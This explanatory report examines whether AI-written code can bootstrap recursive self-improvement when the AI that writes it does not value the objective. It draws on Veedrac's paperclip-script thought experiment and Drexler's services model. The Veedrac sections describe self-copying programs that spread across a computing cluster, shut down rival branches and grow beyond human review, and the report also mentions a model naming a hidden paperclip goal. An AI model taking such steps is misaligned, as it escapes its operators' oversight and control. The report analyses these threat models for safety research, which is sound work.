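# Can AI-written code bootstrap self-improvement if the AI that writes it does not value its objective?

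## What it means to write code for a goal one does not hold

A programmer who writes tax software does not need to care about taxes. She reads the rules, turns them into instructions for a computer and checks the output against a set of worked returns. The finished program computes what people owe equally well whether she admires the tax code or finds it tedious. Her indifference may show where a rule is ambiguous and no worked return covers the case. Otherwise, the program and its tests encode the purpose, and the program can serve it without her further involvement.

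Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write software, and the companies that train them now use some of that software to build the next models. Suppose a model writes a program to produce a more capable AI system but does not itself value more capable AI. Could the program succeed anyway, and could the resulting system then write a better program of the same kind, and so on for many rounds? This repeated process is usually called *bootstrapping*.

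The idea that machines could improve themselves goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his 1965 argument that a machine far better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's premise concerns the machine's ability, but other writers added a motive. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes a definition from a 2007 talk by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who held that any system acting rationally "will want to self-improve itself". Whether self-improvement requires such a motive is disputed.

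In this report, the *writer* is the AI model that produces the code, as distinct from the program itself. The *encoded objective* is the goal or score the program is built to pursue, whether it is stored in a prompt, a test, or a reward function (a formula that assigns a number to behaviour during training).

### From predicted text to an agent

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for each fragment (or token) that might come next. Ordinary software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, and a five-hundred-line program comes out in this way, fragment by fragment. Developers first set the weights by running the model over a huge body of existing text, code included, and adjusting the values to lower the log-loss

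$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token $x_t$ that in fact came next. Prediction is only the base of present practice. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list what developers have added to it, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a high score, such as code that passes its tests), tools and surrounding code.

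The loss describes how developers adjusted the weights, which does not settle what the trained model prefers, if it prefers anything. Reinforcement learning complicates this because it favours outputs that bring about a result, so a model with a long history of such training is less obviously a mere predictor.

Unlike a model that answers one request and stops, an *agent* chooses actions in a loop, observes the results and continues towards a goal. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, the same model becomes an agent once it is placed in a loop with tools and memory. The ordinary code around the model is the *scaffold*, which many researchers call a harness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into tools the model can call, the text the model receives in each call, a memory,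 reusable instructions, and the code that coordinates them.

When an agent repairs tax software, the scaffold puts the instruction, the relevant file and some earlier notes into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request for a test run. The scaffold runs the tests, adds the failures to the text and calls the model again. The model outputs an edit, the scaffold applies it, and this continues until the tests pass or a stopping rule ends the job. Usually the model's weights stay the same throughout, and only text and files carry over from one call to the next. So when an agent works all night on a single bug, at least part of its apparent determination comes from a loop in ordinary code that keeps calling the model.

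### Three relations to an objective

Ordinary speech has one phrase, "having a goal", for situations that differ a good deal.

A writer can encode an objective in a program. A model asked for a chess program writes a function that scores positions and a search that looks for high scores. The program then pursues high scores whenever someone runs it, with no further involvement from the model.

A writer can also *work towards* an objective while a prompt asks it to. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a clear case in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It gives each new Claude model a short program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while the results still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

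A writer can also *value* an objective, meaning that it has a lasting preference for the objective to be achieved. This preference guides its choices across tasks, not only when a prompt asks for it. A model that valued fast training code would lean towards it even when nobody had mentioned speed. It might resist a request to slow some code down for a classroom demonstration, and it might try to pass the preference on if it could shape another model.

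The AI in this question does not value the code's objective, but it must still encode that objective in the program. Whether it has the objective as a goal while working on request is contested, because during the prompt it behaves much as if it wanted the result: it discards failed attempts, finds ways around obstacles and returns to the target. One view is that the goal belongs to the person who wrote the prompt and the model supplies the skill, so nothing remains once the prompt is gone, while another is that steering towards a result through obstacles is having a goal, however briefly.

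This disagreement came up in a comment on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by the pseudonymous author Veedrac whose story begins with a text predictor that its builder believes to be safe. The commenter, writing on the Alignment Forum's copy, objected to the claim that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that how agent-like a system is varies independently of how strongly it can steer towards an outcome. The commenter called this "clearly false" on any reasonable definition of the two. If that is right, an AI that writes code well enough but has no goals may be impossible, and the question's premise would fail at the level of skill where the question matters. If the commenter is wrong, an AI can become more skilled without coming to value anything.

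Changing the prompt is a better way to tell whether an AI values an objective than applying a definition of agency, because agency comes in degrees. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, analyses agency in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and describes agents as differing in how rational they are and how complex their representations are. If an AI stops pursuing an objective when the instruction is removed, or works against it when the instruction is reversed, it was working on request. If a preference appears in unrelated tasks, including ones where acting on it means giving something up, it may be something the AI values. This test can miss preferences that only show in situations nobody tried, but it is a way to check whether a preference persists, which is the right thing to look for.

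Persistence can also come from outside the model. A scaffold that reissues the same prompt every hour for a year keeps the system working toward the same goal, even if the model retains nothing between calls. A system may therefore pursue an objective for a long time even if the model that writes its code does not value that objective.

### What there is to improve

A *successor* is the next system in a series, either a new scaffold around the same model or a newly trained model. The two kinds differ in cost, in how much improvement they allow, and in what happens to the AI that writes the code.

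Improving the scaffold means editing text and code while the weights stay fixed. This takes few resources, and a person can read the changes, but the gains probably have a ceiling. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that there is a best quality $V^*(W)$ that a model with weights $W$ can reach through any scaffold it can construct. Under this assumption, performance levels off at or below $V^*(W)$ once rewriting no longer opens up new kinds of program, and going further requires different weights or a different architecture. The paper also warns that fixed weights do not show that the levelling-off is near, because a rewritten scaffold can widen the range of programs the model can reach.

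Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort the meanings of "self-improvement" by what the process may change: the parameters (weights), the training data, the training objective, the architecture, or the overall code. Classic training changes only the parameters. A model that learns from its own outputs also changes the data, and one that generates its own rewards changes the objective. In their scheme, only full recursive self-improvement can change all five, and they describe it as a theoretical vision that has not yet been carried out.

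When the model writing the code does not value the objective, changing its scaffold is very different from training a new model. If only the scaffold changes, the same model writes every version, and its preferences stay the same. A new training run replaces it with a model that may have different dispositions. If the old model helped define the training objective, any error or omission in that objective becomes part of the system that writes the next round of code.

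Research also involves choosing what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agents at OpenAI now carry out well-defined tasks, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic describes a similar division of work, in which AI's widest remaining gap is in choosing goals.

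Deciding which ideas are worth testing looks like the hardest part of working toward a goal one does not value, because it seems to require caring about something. Code that ranks proposals by expected gain might do the same job, though. Chen and colleagues distinguish this decision from the later task of checking whether an idea worked. Better tests can help with the checking, but their ordering of tests from strong to weak doesn't help with choosing what to test.

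### The four parts of a loop

A bootstrapping loop needs a writer that proposes a change, something that runs the changed code, an *evaluator* that scores the outcome and decides which candidate stays, and a store that keeps what worked so the next round can start from it. The evaluator may be a test suite, a benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks), another model or a person.

Zhou and colleagues give a compact formula for one round. Let $\mathcal{A}_t$ be the system in round $t$, consisting of its models $\mathcal{M}_t$ and its scaffold $\mathcal{H}_t$. Leaving out the design settings, the next system is

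$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = R\big(\mathcal{A}_t,\; F(P(\mathcal{A}_t))\big).$$

The function $P$ uses the current system to build a candidate, and the writer works in this step. $F$ inspects or runs the candidate, scores it, and returns it with feedback. $R$ compares this result with the current system and determines what to keep in the store.

If the candidate is a new version of the tax program, the runner executes it on two hundred worked returns, the evaluator counts the correct answers, and the store keeps the version if the count has gone up. This loop can keep improving the tax program until no errors remain, but it never gets better at making improvements, because the tax program plays no part in writing its successor. If the writer instead revises the scaffold through which it works, and the evaluator counts how many programming tasks the revised agent solves, each retained change helps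 produce the next candidate. The loop could then bootstrap self-improvement, even though its four parts are the same.

The formula has no symbol for the writer's preferences, but this omission does not prove that $P$ could be very good without them. If the writer does not care about the goal, the goal can enter the process only through the prompt and the scores, so the result depends on how well these express it. The two hundred returns are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which is correct tax for everyone. A program that had memorised the two hundred answers would get full marks. A programmer who cared only about the marks might not notice this problem or report it, as one who cared about taxes would.

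Chen and colleagues define "better" in self-improvement as better according to some evaluator, and they trace the failures in their survey to that dependence. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria by which it improves. Nearly all the work in their survey is bounded, usually with automatic scores and a person who audits the outcome.

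### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is bootstrapping in which the gains include the ability to make further gains. Definitions differ mostly over how much human help the term allows. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026), Huamani and Ortutay found that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on improving models as RSI, while others count only fully autonomous work.

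Anthropic's June 2026 definition requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says nobody has achieved. Zhou and colleagues, writing in October 2026, require only that a system modify itself, keep the changes, and use the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications. A coding agent that usefully edits its own scaffold a few times in a row would meet Zhou and colleagues' definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

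According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), agents, people, automated evaluators and computers can together form a self-improving system, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper rejects the idea, suggested by the word "self", that a single program must rewrite its own code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models a whole research and development system rather than an isolated agent.

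The newsletter post *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity in November 2026, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron was for Iron Age smiths. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. A week before the post, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The employee asked who was specifying the tasks, and suspected that people specified most of them, which would make the recursion weak.

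In weak recursion, an AI can contribute code with no stake in the outcome, because people who have a stake choose the tasks and judge the results. Under the weak definitions, the answer to whether such code can bootstrap self-improvement is therefore close to yes. Strong recursion removes those people, so either something else in the loop must make their choices or an evaluator they left behind must be enough. There is no direct evidence on this so far. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

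There are three positions on the strong case. The first, illustrated by Veedrac's story, is that an AI only needs to be good at answering requests, because its answers can carry out the rest of the process. The second is Eric Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI development is a collection of services that improves itself, and none of the services is a self-improving agent. The third, which opposes both, is that an AI able to do this work would have goals of its own and would build only successors that share them. The positions disagree about whether skilled work on request already amounts to having a goal, whether choosing what to try requires a preference, whether an objective survives a series of writers indifferent to it, and whether the gains compound at all.

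## The view that giving good answers is enough

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, April 2022) argues that an AI that only answers questions, but answers them very well, could start a process of self-improvement without having any interest in it. This could happen because a very good answer to a practical question is sometimes a program, and a program can call the AI again.

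The essay is a thought experiment. Veedrac ran no code and measured nothing, and asserts several steps of the story without evidence. But the essay describes how code written by an AI that does not value its objective could lead to a self-improving system, in enough detail for a reader to check each step.

### A predictor built to be safe

Veedrac tells the story in the second person. "You" have built a text predictor with better intuition than any human, and you have read the arguments about AI risk, so you have made sure that it lacks whatever would make it dangerous:

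- It has no wants. Training rewarded it for answering as well as it could, never for gathering resources or becoming a better thinker, so it had no occasion to learn such habits.
- It does not plan. It keeps no memory between runs, and one pass through the network allows for about ten seconds of connected human thought.
- Nothing it works out accumulates. Every run starts from the same knowledge, so its ideas stay within what people can check.
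- It has no sense of itself. It learned from fact and fiction alike, and has no preference for acting in the real world over an imagined one.
- It lacks local facts, such as today's date, who is using it or how a particular factory arranges its machines.
- It is not robust. It consists of a great many specialised tricks, with no general method of reasoning that someone could simply run for longer.

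Veedrac then interrupts the story to ask which of these points fails. Veedrac complains that people who worry about limited models rarely describe a specific failure, and that people who think only stronger models are dangerous rarely say how strong a model must be.

A commenter called janus, who had read only as far as this interruption, disputed most of the list. janus wrote that even if the model has no wants, the characters it predicts do. Human writing is full of plans, so a model that predicts it well must predict planning too. A model that writes into its own prompt can also use that text later. A few pages are enough to draft a plan, revise it and copy the important parts before they drop out of the context window.

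Veedrac replied that a model able to work around a short memory might still never do it, because hardly any training text encourages doing so and training would penalise a model that did it unprompted. Veedrac admitted that this might not hold for some future model, and added that most of what janus described does happen later in the story, in the programs that the model writes.

The distinction janus draws matters more than the reply to it for deciding whether the writer must value the objective. A character's wants last as long as the text that describes the character, and they disappear with the character when the prompt changes. They are therefore closer to work done on request than to anything the model values.

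That changes if training settles on a single character. Companies make assistants in roughly this way, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). A model first learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the product behaves. The Assistant's preferences could appear in every conversation, which is much closer to valuing something. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying model also has goals. One view is that it is a neutral engine and only the characters have goals, while the opposite view is that it has alien goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant.

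They describe a want that came from a prompt. When they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and suspect that the model drew on stories about AI. They also note that an assistant learns it is an AI soon after its later training begins, so the item about having no sense of itself no longer fits well.

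Veedrac's argument does not require any real model to match the list, because it concerns only what would follow if one did. But anyone who applies the story to present assistants has to show separately that those assistants are indifferent.

### The script

In the story, you need paperclips. You ask for the best way to get a lot of them by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. You ask for a better way, and it returns a short shell script, which is a list of commands for a computer to carry out. Simplified and reworded, it looks like this:

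```
GOAL = "This text belongs to a program for getting as many
        paperclips as it can by tomorrow. To ask the model
        anything, send this text and then your question."
```

ideas = ask_model(GOAL + "Give some ideas, one per line.")

for each idea in ideas:
    code = ask_model(GOAL + "Write code to carry out: " + idea)
    run(code)
```

The script prompts the model for ideas, then makes a separate call to get code for each one, and the computer runs whatever code comes back. If one idea is to order from every office supplier in the country, another run of the model, with no memory of the first, receives that idea and returns a program that places the orders.

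The encoded objective is a sentence of ordinary English. The script puts it before every question, so the model needs no memory of it. The same passage explains how to call the model again and includes an instruction to begin any such call with the passage itself. Code that follows this instruction passes the objective to the calls it makes, and they can pass it on in the same way. The script guarantees only the call for ideas and the calls for code. Further nested calls happen only if a returned program contains a call of its own.

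The story's narrator calls this a minimal program, and perhaps less than that. The command for calling the model is a plausible invention, since the model has no information about how its builder runs it. The printed script also misspells the variable that holds the idea. A shell normally replaces an unknown variable with nothing, so the idea would be missing from each later request for code. The mistake is presumably Veedrac's own, but it is a fair example of what can go wrong when a computer runs untested code.

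The script has two of the four parts of a bootstrapping loop, a writer and something that runs the code. It lacks an evaluator, because nothing counts paperclips or reads what the programs print, and a store, because nothing saves the results. The process can improve only if the generated programs supply the two missing parts.

Veedrac nevertheless calls this first script an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) identifies features that make a system more of an agent, including pursuing a complex goal without being told how, acting with little supervision, using tools, and letting the model's output determine what the program does next. The script finds its own methods, works unsupervised and runs code, so it partly qualifies. But its steps run in a fixed loop, and no result changes what happens next, whereas even a thermostat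 responds to the temperature it measures. A program launched by the script could become an agent in the full sense if it used its results to choose its next step.

### How the programs multiply

Veedrac imagines several outcomes if someone runs the script. It might crash, do something annoying but harmless like submitting a large number of orders, or grow.

Growth begins when a call returns a suggestion about the process itself, such as Veedrac's example of measuring how much time remains and giving that figure to later calls. To suggest this, the model has to treat managing the process as part of the task, although the prompt mentions only paperclips. A commenter, DPiepgrass, could not see why it would. Veedrac had written that the model has no conception of itself, and DPiepgrass asked how such a model could consider its role in a larger system.

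Veedrac answered that the prompt can supply the facts. A call could receive a prompt that describes the whole tree of programs, its goal and the resources that further calls would use, followed by a question about which tasks would help most. The model would not have to believe any of this to continue the text competently, and a competent continuation would propose better coordination. This works once such a prompt exists, but the original prompt contains much less. Some earlier call must therefore have written the better prompt, and the essay assumes that it did.

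The suggestion about time also needs more than an extra subtask. The running script's text is fixed, so a program can change how later calls work only by writing a new version of the script. Veedrac compares the result to a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. The new version must run and must contain the sentence about paperclips, or the objective will not be passed on. This version is also the first successor in the story, a new scaffold around the same model.

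The new version also prompts for ideas, and some of the answers are ways to improve it. Programs launch other programs, examine the computer they run on and add what they find to later prompts. They spread to other machines in the local cluster wherever the builder's command history shows how to reach them. Many of the programs may fail, but Veedrac points out that only one branch needs to survive.

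A little arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose that each working program launches $k$ others, and that each of those works with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Starting from one program, the expected number of working programs in generation $n$ is

$$(kp)^n.$$

With five launches and a one-in-ten chance of success, $kp$ is 0.5 and the line is certain to die out eventually. With a three-in-ten chance, $kp$ is 1.5 and the tenth generation has about 58 working programs on average, though some lines still die early. Veedrac gives no such figures and assumes a model good enough for growth. The formula also counts all programs that run, so a large population may contain no improvements.

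Little improves at this stage of the story. Many branches repeat one another's work with no way to detect it, and every call uses a large model, so the search wastes most of its computing power. Then one branch begins to record the outputs of the programs beneath it in a database on disk, so later calls can start from what earlier ones found. The database removes one of the original safety properties, that nothing accumulates, without changing the model, because the memory is in a file. Someone or something must still choose which records to read back, since each call can take in only a limited amount of text.

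The branch with the database next prompts the model to summarise and criticise its situation. The answers describe the branch as better coordinated than the others, and it shuts them down. It keeps copies of their programs so that it can check later whether it is preserving their purpose. Eli Tyre, another commenter, asked how a branch could shut down the others when a program appeared to have access only to the outputs of its own children. Veedrac explained that the branches are ordinary processes on the same computer with the same permissions, so any of them can run the command that ends another. The shutdown therefore depends on how the builder configured the machine, and separate permissions for each program would probably prevent it.

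Veedrac then moves straight to a "civilization of programs" that pursues paperclips without limit, and soon after to the reader's death. The essay does not describe how a well-organised set of programs on one cluster would become a system that can kill people.

### What the growth depends on

On this view, self-improvement requires five things: a model that writes working code and sensible prompts (competence), a computer that runs its output (execution), some way to tell better versions from worse ones (feedback), a place to keep what worked (retention), and enough computing power to keep going through failed attempts. The model does not need to want the objective, whether that is paperclips or better AI. If the process stalls, it will be because one of these five is missing, and a builder can withhold at least execution, retention and computing power by ordinary engineering.

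Feedback is the weakest part of the story. The deadline is tomorrow, and the growth takes minutes, so nothing measures progress towards paperclips while the branches compete. A branch wins because the model judges it well coordinated. The same model wrote the code, so it may miss its own mistakes when it judges the branches. The survey by Chen and colleagues found that researchers who run loops of this kind usually use an automatic score at this point. Without one, the programs could become more elaborate with each version but no better at anything.

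Veedrac assumes a competent model from the start. The commenter nick lacombe said the model must still be smart enough to combine the outputs of its many calls into something that converges on one goal, and Veedrac agreed. But can a model become that capable by learning to predict text?

Veedrac thinks that training on a huge range of texts gives a model "a small sliver of general optimality", meaning some skill that carries over to new problems. Another commenter, dkirmani, called general optimality a fake concept, because no compression program can shrink every possible book. By this argument, a predictor is good only on some kinds of text, so its success with internet text is poor evidence of how well it would search among designs unlike anything found there. Veedrac replied that the objection holds only in a world where no observation is related to any other.

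Real software problems have structure that a model can learn. How far skill learned from existing text extends to new designs is an empirical question, and the essay includes no measurements of it.

### Why the best answer can be an agent

An older worry about question-answering AI was that it might want to give good answers so much that it would take drastic steps to do so. Veedrac explains the script without assuming that the model wanted to give good answers. In this explanation, training selected the model for good answers, a program that tries many ideas was a good answer, and the model knew enough about language models and shell scripts to find it.

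In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac uses "optimality" for how close a thing comes to the best possible answer. A nuclear weapon and a line of best fit on a chart both rank high by that measure, though neither pursues anything. Veedrac sees agency as mainly a way to put such power to use. In the title's metaphor, the danger lies in optimality, the tiger, and agents are the teeth it bites with.

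On this account, banning agents achieves little. If you forbid the model to call itself, it recommends another model and supplies the prompt. Even if you accept only its advice on a paperclip factory, it helps you invent self-copying machines, which the wrong instructions could make deadly. This differs from the economic argument that agents outcompete tools, because here a customer who asked only for a tool's advice still gets an agent.

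The argument is much stronger for some questions than for others. Tyre observed that most extremely optimised outputs are harmless. For example, a measurement of a piece of wood to the nearest atom is still just a number on paper. Veedrac accepted the example but attributed its safety to the narrow range of possible answers. A request for a better way to get paperclips doesn't limit the means, and a request for a better AI system is at least as open-ended.

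*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) runs into the same difficulty. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that is designed to resemble Veedrac's predictor. The AI answers questions about the world with probabilities, keeps no lasting internal state, and is not rewarded in training for any outcome outside the computer. The paper concedes that risks could return if someone asks the AI for plans of action. Generating highly probable plans might work much like maximising a reward, and if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the AI could produce plans that exploit gaps in them. As part of the remedy, the paper proposes a separate check that rejects an action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. An AI that wants nothing can therefore still produce a plan genuinely aimed at a goal, so the safeguard has to act before the plan is carried out.

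Veedrac also compares the story with evolution. Natural selection produced mammals that care for their young, but it gave them no knowledge of genes and no desire to fill the universe with copies of their own. It also produced human intelligence, and human societies now act too fast for evolution to control. Veedrac writes that if people explore the stars, they will go for human reasons. Training corresponds to evolution. It never selected for a self-improving network of programs or scored the model on a prompt like the one about paperclips, but the skill it did select for made such a network possible.

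The comparison with natural selection supports the claim that a process without goals can produce something that has them. It gives weaker support to the claim that the programs would grow, because natural selection tested each generation in the real world, while the paperclip programs are tested only by the model's own criticism. It also raises a problem for the story, since people did not adopt spreading their genes as their goal, and a network of programs might likewise drift away from making paperclips.

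In another comment, David Udell restated the story as one where a somewhat coherent optimiser produces a fully coherent one by chance. The second system, Udell wrote, need not inherit the goals of the first, which may have been too incoherent to have any. Veedrac rejected Udell's assumption that optimality and coherent pursuit of a goal are the same thing, and had chosen the example to keep any such pursuit out of the model. Even if Veedrac is right, Udell's restatement describes how an indifferent writer can produce a system with a goal, but gives no reason to expect that the goal will be the one in the prompt. In the story, the sentence about paperclips remains because each program happens to copy it correctly.

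### Thinking and acting

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who called the independence of agency and optimisation power "clearly false", also objected that people have to think while they carry out a plan as well as while they make it. He therefore considered it very misleading to imagine a planner that works out every step in advance and an agent that merely executes the result. He granted that a perfect answerer may, in the limit, be one line of code away from an agent, but he thought reasoning from the limit confuses people about realistic systems.

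Veedrac replied that the story contains no finished plan. The model produces each step when the loop prompts it. Being able to think of a good next action, given what has happened so far, is different from being the agent that takes it.

This answers the objection as Ngo put it. In an ordinary coding agent, too, thinking and acting alternate, but the model does the thinking and the scaffold does the acting. But a model may need long practice at extended tasks, with rewards for results, before its next steps are good enough, and such practice may also give it lasting goals. A skilled but indifferent model would then be possible in principle but rare. Veedrac's example avoids this problem by assuming that its model became brilliant almost entirely through prediction.

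Ngo also felt that the essay read more like a story than an argument. He later said that he had not read it very carefully and might have misunderstood it, but he thought his concerns still applied. His complaint is fair for the account of growth, which often gives vivid detail instead of reasons. The script is short enough for anyone to check line by line, so the complaint is less fair there.

### The code that nobody ran

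In what Veedrac calls the true ending, you read the script, decide not to run it and get on with your day. This suggests that an indifferent writer is safer than one with aims of its own. An AI that wanted its script to run might argue for running it or disguise what the script does. Veedrac raises this point and does not rebut it.

The commenter Kronopath doubted that people would show such restraint, and linked to a tool that let users operate a computer terminal in plain English through GPT-3, an early language model. Kronopath wrote that if a program like the one in the story existed, someone would run it, and someone might build a tool to run it at the press of a button. Veedrac was not worried about GPT-3 and did not want readers to conclude only that they should avoid running code from neural networks. Code is a quick and precise way for text to affect the world, but there are many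 others.

Kronopath was right about people, who now routinely let coding agents run a model's code because the next step depends on the result. The kind of restraint in the story works only if a person reads and understands the code before it runs. The first script takes a few moments to read, but nobody is reading the code by the time programs are rewriting programs across a cluster.

Veedrac says explicitly that the system evolves around the model, which is no smarter than before. If a fixed model has a ceiling, however good its scaffold, the paperclip programs will reach it too, unless one of them trains a new model, and in the story none does. A variation comes closer to this. In it, you ask the model only for help with technologies that already exist. Its answers to these engineering questions greatly improve computers, which makes AI easier to build, and other people use them to build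 the successor that kills everyone.

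## The view that AI development improves itself without a self-improving agent

In Veedrac's story, self-improvement begins when someone runs a script. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts with the research and development that people already use to make AI systems. He argues that this process can speed itself up, with no obvious limit, even if no system inside it is trying to improve itself.

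Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote the work at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against a common picture of advanced AI in which a single system pursues some goal in the world and repeatedly rewrites itself to pursue it better, until it far exceeds human intelligence. Drexler thinks this picture is based on the human mind, the only high intelligence we know. A person learns, decides and acts in one body, but software developers usually separate these activities. For example, they train a translation system on text from many sources, test it, stop updating it, and distribute copies that translate without learning.

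### Research as a set of tasks

Drexler uses *service* to mean a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Comprehensive AI Services is his name for a stage at which such services cover almost every task, including developing new services. He equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new services, so a group of systems that can produce a new capability whenever someone needs one is generally intelligent, even if each system does only one job.

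Drexler's argument for recursive improvement assumes that progress in AI will let machines take over or speed up any task that people do. These tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, so progress in AI will speed up that research and bring the next advance sooner. The argument depends mostly on this assumption. Anyone who thinks that choosing a research direction differs in kind from other work will reject it, and Drexler himself expected fundamentally new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But he pointed out that partial automation was already helping. By 2017, programs could search for better network designs and better rules for adjusting weights, within limits that people had set.

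On this account, the development process can produce agents but needs no general-purpose agent inside it. Drexler sees little to gain from adding one, because a self-improving agent would have to contain everything that AI research does, and "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". Before a system could rewrite itself into something superhuman, it would have to be good at developing AI. Its builders could already use that skill in ordinary research, where they can inspect and test each part. Developers would therefore have an alternative to the self-improving agent, though they might not all choose it.

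### One turn of the cycle

To see how the work might divide, suppose that a company wants a model that writes better training code, and that the company has automated every step.

| Step | What happens | What counts as success at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A language model reads the records of past runs and lists forty changes to the training method | The changes are new, and a second model predicts a gain from them |
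| Implement | A coding model turns one proposal into a program | The program runs and passes its tests |
| Train | Ordinary software runs the program, which adjusts the weights of a new model | The loss falls far enough within the budget |
| Test | A test program gives the new model coding tasks kept out of its training | Each answer receives a correct score |
| Select | A short routine compares the total with the current model's total | The model with the higher total stays |
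| Deploy | Software puts the winner in the place of the old coding model | The service keeps running without new errors |

The new model writes the code in the next round, so the process is a bootstrapping loop. The company wants better training code, but no component has to value that objective. The coding model needs only a specification and the skill to meet it, the training software has no preferences, and the selection step compares two numbers. The coding model's indifference does no harm as long as the tests catch its bad programs.

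A forecast can replace the desire for progress even in the proposing step, where one would most expect that desire to matter. A model might predict which change will help without wanting the improvement, just as a forecaster can accurately predict rain without wanting it. Whether models can forecast the value of research well enough is an empirical question. Bad forecasts are also expensive, because the company discovers them in the test step, after it has paid for the training run.

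Drexler adds that optimisation keeps components on task. If developers select a component for speed and economy, they select against any computing it spends on other matters, so it will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is persuasive for a translator that handles one sentence at a time, but less so for a model that works on a research problem for days. Planning ahead and obtaining resources are part of that model's job, so developers would select for them.

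The cycle as a whole can still have a direction. Drexler calls this tendency a *tropism*, the biological term for a plant's growth towards light. Companies compete and customers pay for better systems, so each company funds work on better AI. Together, these efforts push steadily towards more intelligence and more resources, although each job has a limited scope and an end. Drexler compares this to the global economy, which develops technology without a will of its own. If he is right, the persistence that Omohundro attributed to a rational machine's motives can come from how people arrange and pay for the work.

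### Where people's goals come in

Something must still direct the loop toward better training code. Drexler divides human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. Someone who reads every program before it runs is participating, and the loop has to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results from outside, such as by choosing the coding tasks in the test step or reporting that a high-scoring model is useless in practice. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of computers and the abilities of the products, so that someone can intervene if any of these looks dangerous. Drexler concludes that developers can give up participation to gain speed while keeping guidance and monitoring.

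That conclusion is too optimistic, because slow human guidance lets the loop go further in a wrong direction even though it doesn't delay the loop. People need time to find out whether a better score meant a better system. If the loop completes a cycle every day and people reassess its tests once a month, thirty successors may build on the same mistake before anyone corrects it.

Drexler limits the danger by separating basic research from applications. He thinks a new training algorithm needs little human guidance because it affects only other research, whereas a product that deals with patients or drivers needs a great deal. Language models blur this distinction. Anthropic's Claude, for example, rewrites training code inside the company and is also the product the company sells.

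He also suggests that machines could learn to predict what people would approve of by training on news, fiction, law and advice columns. Services could use these predictions when they interpret a request or choose between designs. A model can predict disapproval without sharing it, so the development loop could use information about human values even if no component holds those values.

Drexler usually describes the improvement as "asymptotically" recursive, meaning that automation approaches completeness but may never reach it. As automation increases, each hour of human work yields more progress. His model therefore starts as weak recursion, with people choosing the tasks, and moves towards strong recursion.

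### What language models changed

Drexler's work appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. In 2023 he compared it with what had happened since. He had imagined many specialised systems that each provided one service, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the services model could accommodate this, because developers can fit a general model to a narrow role with some further training or just a prompt.

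In 2019 he argued that building every ability into one agent would be harder than connecting separate systems. Language models, however, combined many abilities in one system, and he conceded that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. He still saw no good reason to build powerful general agents, but he now thought that they were easier to build than he had supposed and that people would probably build them.

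He also observed that a language model can become highly capable without having goals, and can then play the part of a system that has them. He thought that a model that plays the part well enough becomes such a system, and that the prompt determines whether its goal is a small task or conquering the world. A model whose goal depends on the prompt in this way is working on request. The update therefore gives an AI writer that is indifferent to its objective more power than the 2019 model did, because the same writer can fill any role in the cycle.

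Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes how, in practice, tools drive this process by removing friction from research. Its best example is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires knowing how the loss changes with each weight. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for every new type of model, which was slow and led to errors. Then programs such as Theano automated the calculation, and far more people could try new designs. Theano computed derivatives and had no goals for the future of AI, but it helped bring about the rapid progress that followed.

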